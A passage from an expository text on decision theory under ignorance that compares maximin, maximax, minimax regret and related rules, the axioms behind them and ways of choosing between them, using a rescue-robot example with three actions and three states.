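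Convexity is the only axiom in Milnor's list that separates these two rules, because maximax violates it and the other rule satisfies it. The designers therefore cannot apply the axiom they would need to choose between waiting and the east wall.

Also requiring that an action rank above any action it weakly dominates doesn't help us choose between the rules, because no rule then meets all the conditions. Gustafsson proved this without using cardinal values. He notes that the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret violate this stronger requirement too.

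### Rules that can imitate one another

One rule can often reproduce another's choices, so some of these conflicts might seem superficial. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) compares maximin and minimax regret with the *competitive ratio*, which computer scientists use to judge programs that must act before receiving all their input. For each action, this rule divides the best value available in each state by the action's value in that state, then picks the action whose largest ratio is smallest.

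A policy here ranks an agent's actions, without ties, for every set of states the agent might consider possible. If maximin, minimax regret or the competitive ratio produces a given policy under some assignment of values, each of the other two rules also produces it under some assignment, possibly a different one.

For part of the proof, we can define value as minus the regret, so an agent that minimises its largest regret also maximises its smallest value. To get from regrets to ratios, we can replace each value u with 2^u, which turns differences into ratios.

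In the robot's table, for example, maximin selects A and minimax regret selects B when the ranks are used as values. But if minimax regret uses the low-gap numbers, it ranks the three actions in the same order as maximin. The two rules then also agree for every other set of the three states.

The rules can disagree even when the values are fixed. Brafman and Tennenholtz give an example in which four rules select four different actions.

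| First state | Second state | Rule that selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | Minimax regret |
| 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| 30 | 21 | Maximin |
| 70 | 1 | Maximax |

The restriction to policies without ties also matters. When both infections are possible, maximin ties the drug that cures the first with the one that only relieves it, because neither helps with the second. If these are the only two options, no values make minimax regret reproduce maximin's policy. The drugs tie when only the second infection is possible, so both must have zero regret in that case. Minimax regret then prefers the cure when both infections are possible.

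The result means that someone who observes only an agent's choices may be unable to tell which of the three rules it follows. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz work backwards from an agent's choices to values that would explain them, whereas Milnor takes the values as given. They add that values have meaning only together with a rule, so a maximin agent's choices look reasonable under the values that maximin assigns to it. Their approach is a fair way to describe an existing agent, but the robot's designers ranked the outcomes before choosing a rule, and they aren't free to adjust the values until the rules agree.

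### One formula for almost every rule

Chu and Halpern's *generalised expected utility*, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, keeps the form of expected utility but allows other kinds of value and likelihood, and other operations in place of multiplication and addition.

Expected utility becomes maximin if we replace addition with taking the smaller of two values, and give every possible event the same likelihood, chosen so that weighting by it leaves values unchanged. The "sum" for each option is then the value of its worst outcome.

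For minimax regret, taking the smaller value again replaces addition, and subtracting the logarithm of the likelihood from the value replaces multiplication. With the ranks as values, the best available outcomes in the robot's three states are 9, 7 and 8. The construction gives these states likelihoods of 1, e⁻² and e⁻¹, which adds 0, 2 and 1 to the values in them. The lowest results are then 3 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. B has the highest of these, so it wins, as it does under minimax regret.

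Chu and Halpern prove that the formula represents a rule exactly when the rule meets two conditions. It must rank actions that guarantee a value in the order of those values, and it must treat two actions alike if they have the same value in every state. A rule that uses likelihoods must treat two actions alike whenever they give each value the same likelihood. If we may also recode values and likelihoods while keeping their order, the rule only has to rank actions with guaranteed outcomes in the order of those outcomes, which almost every serious rule does.

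The theorem gives researchers a common notation for comparing rules. But it doesn't show that one rule is better than another, since maximin and minimax regret both fit the formula and still give different verdicts about the robot. The "likelihoods" also don't have to be beliefs. If rubble blocks the west wall, the likelihood of s2 in the construction falls from e⁻² to e⁻⁵, although the robot has learned nothing about where the survivors are.

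### Picking a rule by its axioms

Designers could decide which axioms matter most for the machine they are building. The lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (TU Delft, 2010) rank axioms this way for their own field. They rate row adjunction as particularly important, column linearity as less important and column duplication as not important at all, so they favour equal probabilities.

A rescue robot may need different priorities. Rubble can remove options at any moment, which is a reason to favour row adjunction. If the robot's designers also have no principled way to divide the possibilities into states, column duplication matters too, and assigning the states equal probabilities becomes hard to defend.

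This is better than choosing a rule by its name or popularity, because the choice depends on facts about the machine's work. But it doesn't decide between maximin and maximax, which both satisfy the two axioms. Preferring one requires a view about how cautious to be with other people's lives.

### Letting the rules vote

Designers who find several rules plausible might follow the majority, but the majority does not always select an option. Suppose the possible outcomes have values of 15, 16 and 17 for option A, 2, 18 and 26 for B, and 1, 24 and 25 for C. Maximin compares the worst outcomes and ranks the options A, B, C. Maximax compares the best outcomes and ranks them B, C, A. If each option's outcomes are equally probable, the options can be ranked by their totals, which are 48 for A, 46 for B and 50 for C, giving the order C, A, B. Two of the three rules therefore rank A above B, two rank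 B above C, and two rank C above A, so every option loses to another by majority.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | B | C |
| Maximax | B | C | A |
| Equal probabilities | C | A | B |

Two of the three rules rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. The majority ranking is therefore cyclic, as in Condorcet's voting paradox.

The Borda rule would avoid the cycle, but the result would then depend on which other actions are on the list. The result of any vote also depends on which rules are included. Leximin and the Cohen–Jaffray rule give the same verdict as maximin in the robot case, so counting them separately gives the option of waiting three votes for what is largely one idea.

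Klaus Nehring's *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000) proposes a compromise between possible beliefs instead of a vote between rules. The agent has suspended judgment among several probability assignments. In complete ignorance, the most extreme of these each give one state probability 1. The agent chooses as if these extreme assignments were parties to a negotiation, using a solution from bargaining theory meant to give each party the same share of the most it could have gained.

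To apply this idea to the robot, we let it choose at random and measure its gain in each state from the worst outcome available there. With the ranks as values, tossing a fair coin between the two walls maximizes the smallest share of the possible gain that the robot achieves in any state. It achieves half in s1 and s2, and two thirds in s3. With the low-gap numbers, the robot should instead wait with a probability of about 18%, take the east wall with 42% and the west wall with 40%.

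The proposal therefore needs cardinal values, but fewer comparisons than a sum would. It uses how far each outcome lies between the worst and best available outcomes in the same state, without comparing gaps across states. The choice also depends on the whole set of available actions. Nehring defends this by arguing that the best option is a compromise, not the winner of a series of pairwise comparisons. Anyone who rejects minimax regret for breaking row adjunction would need to accept that defence to adopt this proposal.

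### Applying a rule to the choice of rule

Another idea is to treat the rules themselves as options. In the robot's case, following maximin means waiting, following maximax means cutting through the east wall, and following the Borda rule means cutting through the west wall. Choosing among these rules is then the same decision as before. Maximin selects maximin, because waiting has the best worst outcome, and maximax selects maximax.

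A rule used to choose between rules does not always select itself. In the example where minimax regret selects A until rubble blocks the west wall, and then B, maximax selects B before the blockage. If the designers are choosing only between these two rules at that point, their options are A and B. With only those two options, minimax regret selects B, so using it to choose between the rules leads the designers to follow maximax.

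Anyone who uses a rule to choose between conflicting rules needs a reason to trust it, and justifying it with a third rule raises the same question again. The designers can stop this regress at any point, but they then have to defend stopping there.

### Finding one more fact

It may be easier to remove the conflict than to settle it. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three states, waiting has a higher expected utility than the east wall exactly when

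p₂ × [u(4) − u(2)] > p₁ × [u(9) − u(3)] + p₃ × [u(6) − u(5)].

No fact about values can settle this without probabilities, because s2 might be certain or impossible. A fact about likelihood can settle it without values only if it shows that s2 is certain or impossible. But an agent that already has one kind of information may need only one fact of the other kind.

| What the agent already has | Added fact | Better action |
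|---|---|---|
| Only the ranking | s2 is impossible | B |
| Only the ranking | s2 is certain | A |
| The ranking and equally likely states | The step from 2 to 3 is at least twice the step from 4 to 9 | A |
| The ranking and equally likely states | The step from 2 to 3 is no larger than the step from 4 to 9 | B |
| The low-gap values | s2 has a probability above 3/8 | A |
| The low-gap values | s2 has a probability below 1/11 | B |

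The facts about steps only compare one step with another, so nobody has to put a number on any outcome. If the step from 2 to 3 is between one and two times the step from 4 to 9, the designers also have to consider the step from 5 to 6.

Getting information usually has drawbacks, and the rules can conflict over whether to accept them. Suppose a scan would reveal the state, but the delay would make every outcome slightly worse without dropping it below the next outcome on the list. The robot would then take the best action in each state and get outcomes just below 9, 7 and 8. Maximin recommends the scan. Maximax rejects it, because the east wall might still lead to outcome 9 itself. If the states are equally likely, likely dominance also rejects it, because going straight through the west wall turns out slightly better in two of the three states. It does so even though the scan would prevent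 everyone's death in s1, which is a strong reason not to use likely dominance to decide when to seek information.

Referring the choice to a person helps if that person knows more about the building or can compare the steps in value. But it isn't neutral, because the robot has lost contact with its operators and can only refer the choice by waiting for a human crew, which is already one of its three actions. If it waits, the people inside end up worse off in s2 and s3 than if it had cut through the west wall. The designers can avoid this by comparing the steps before they send the robot out.
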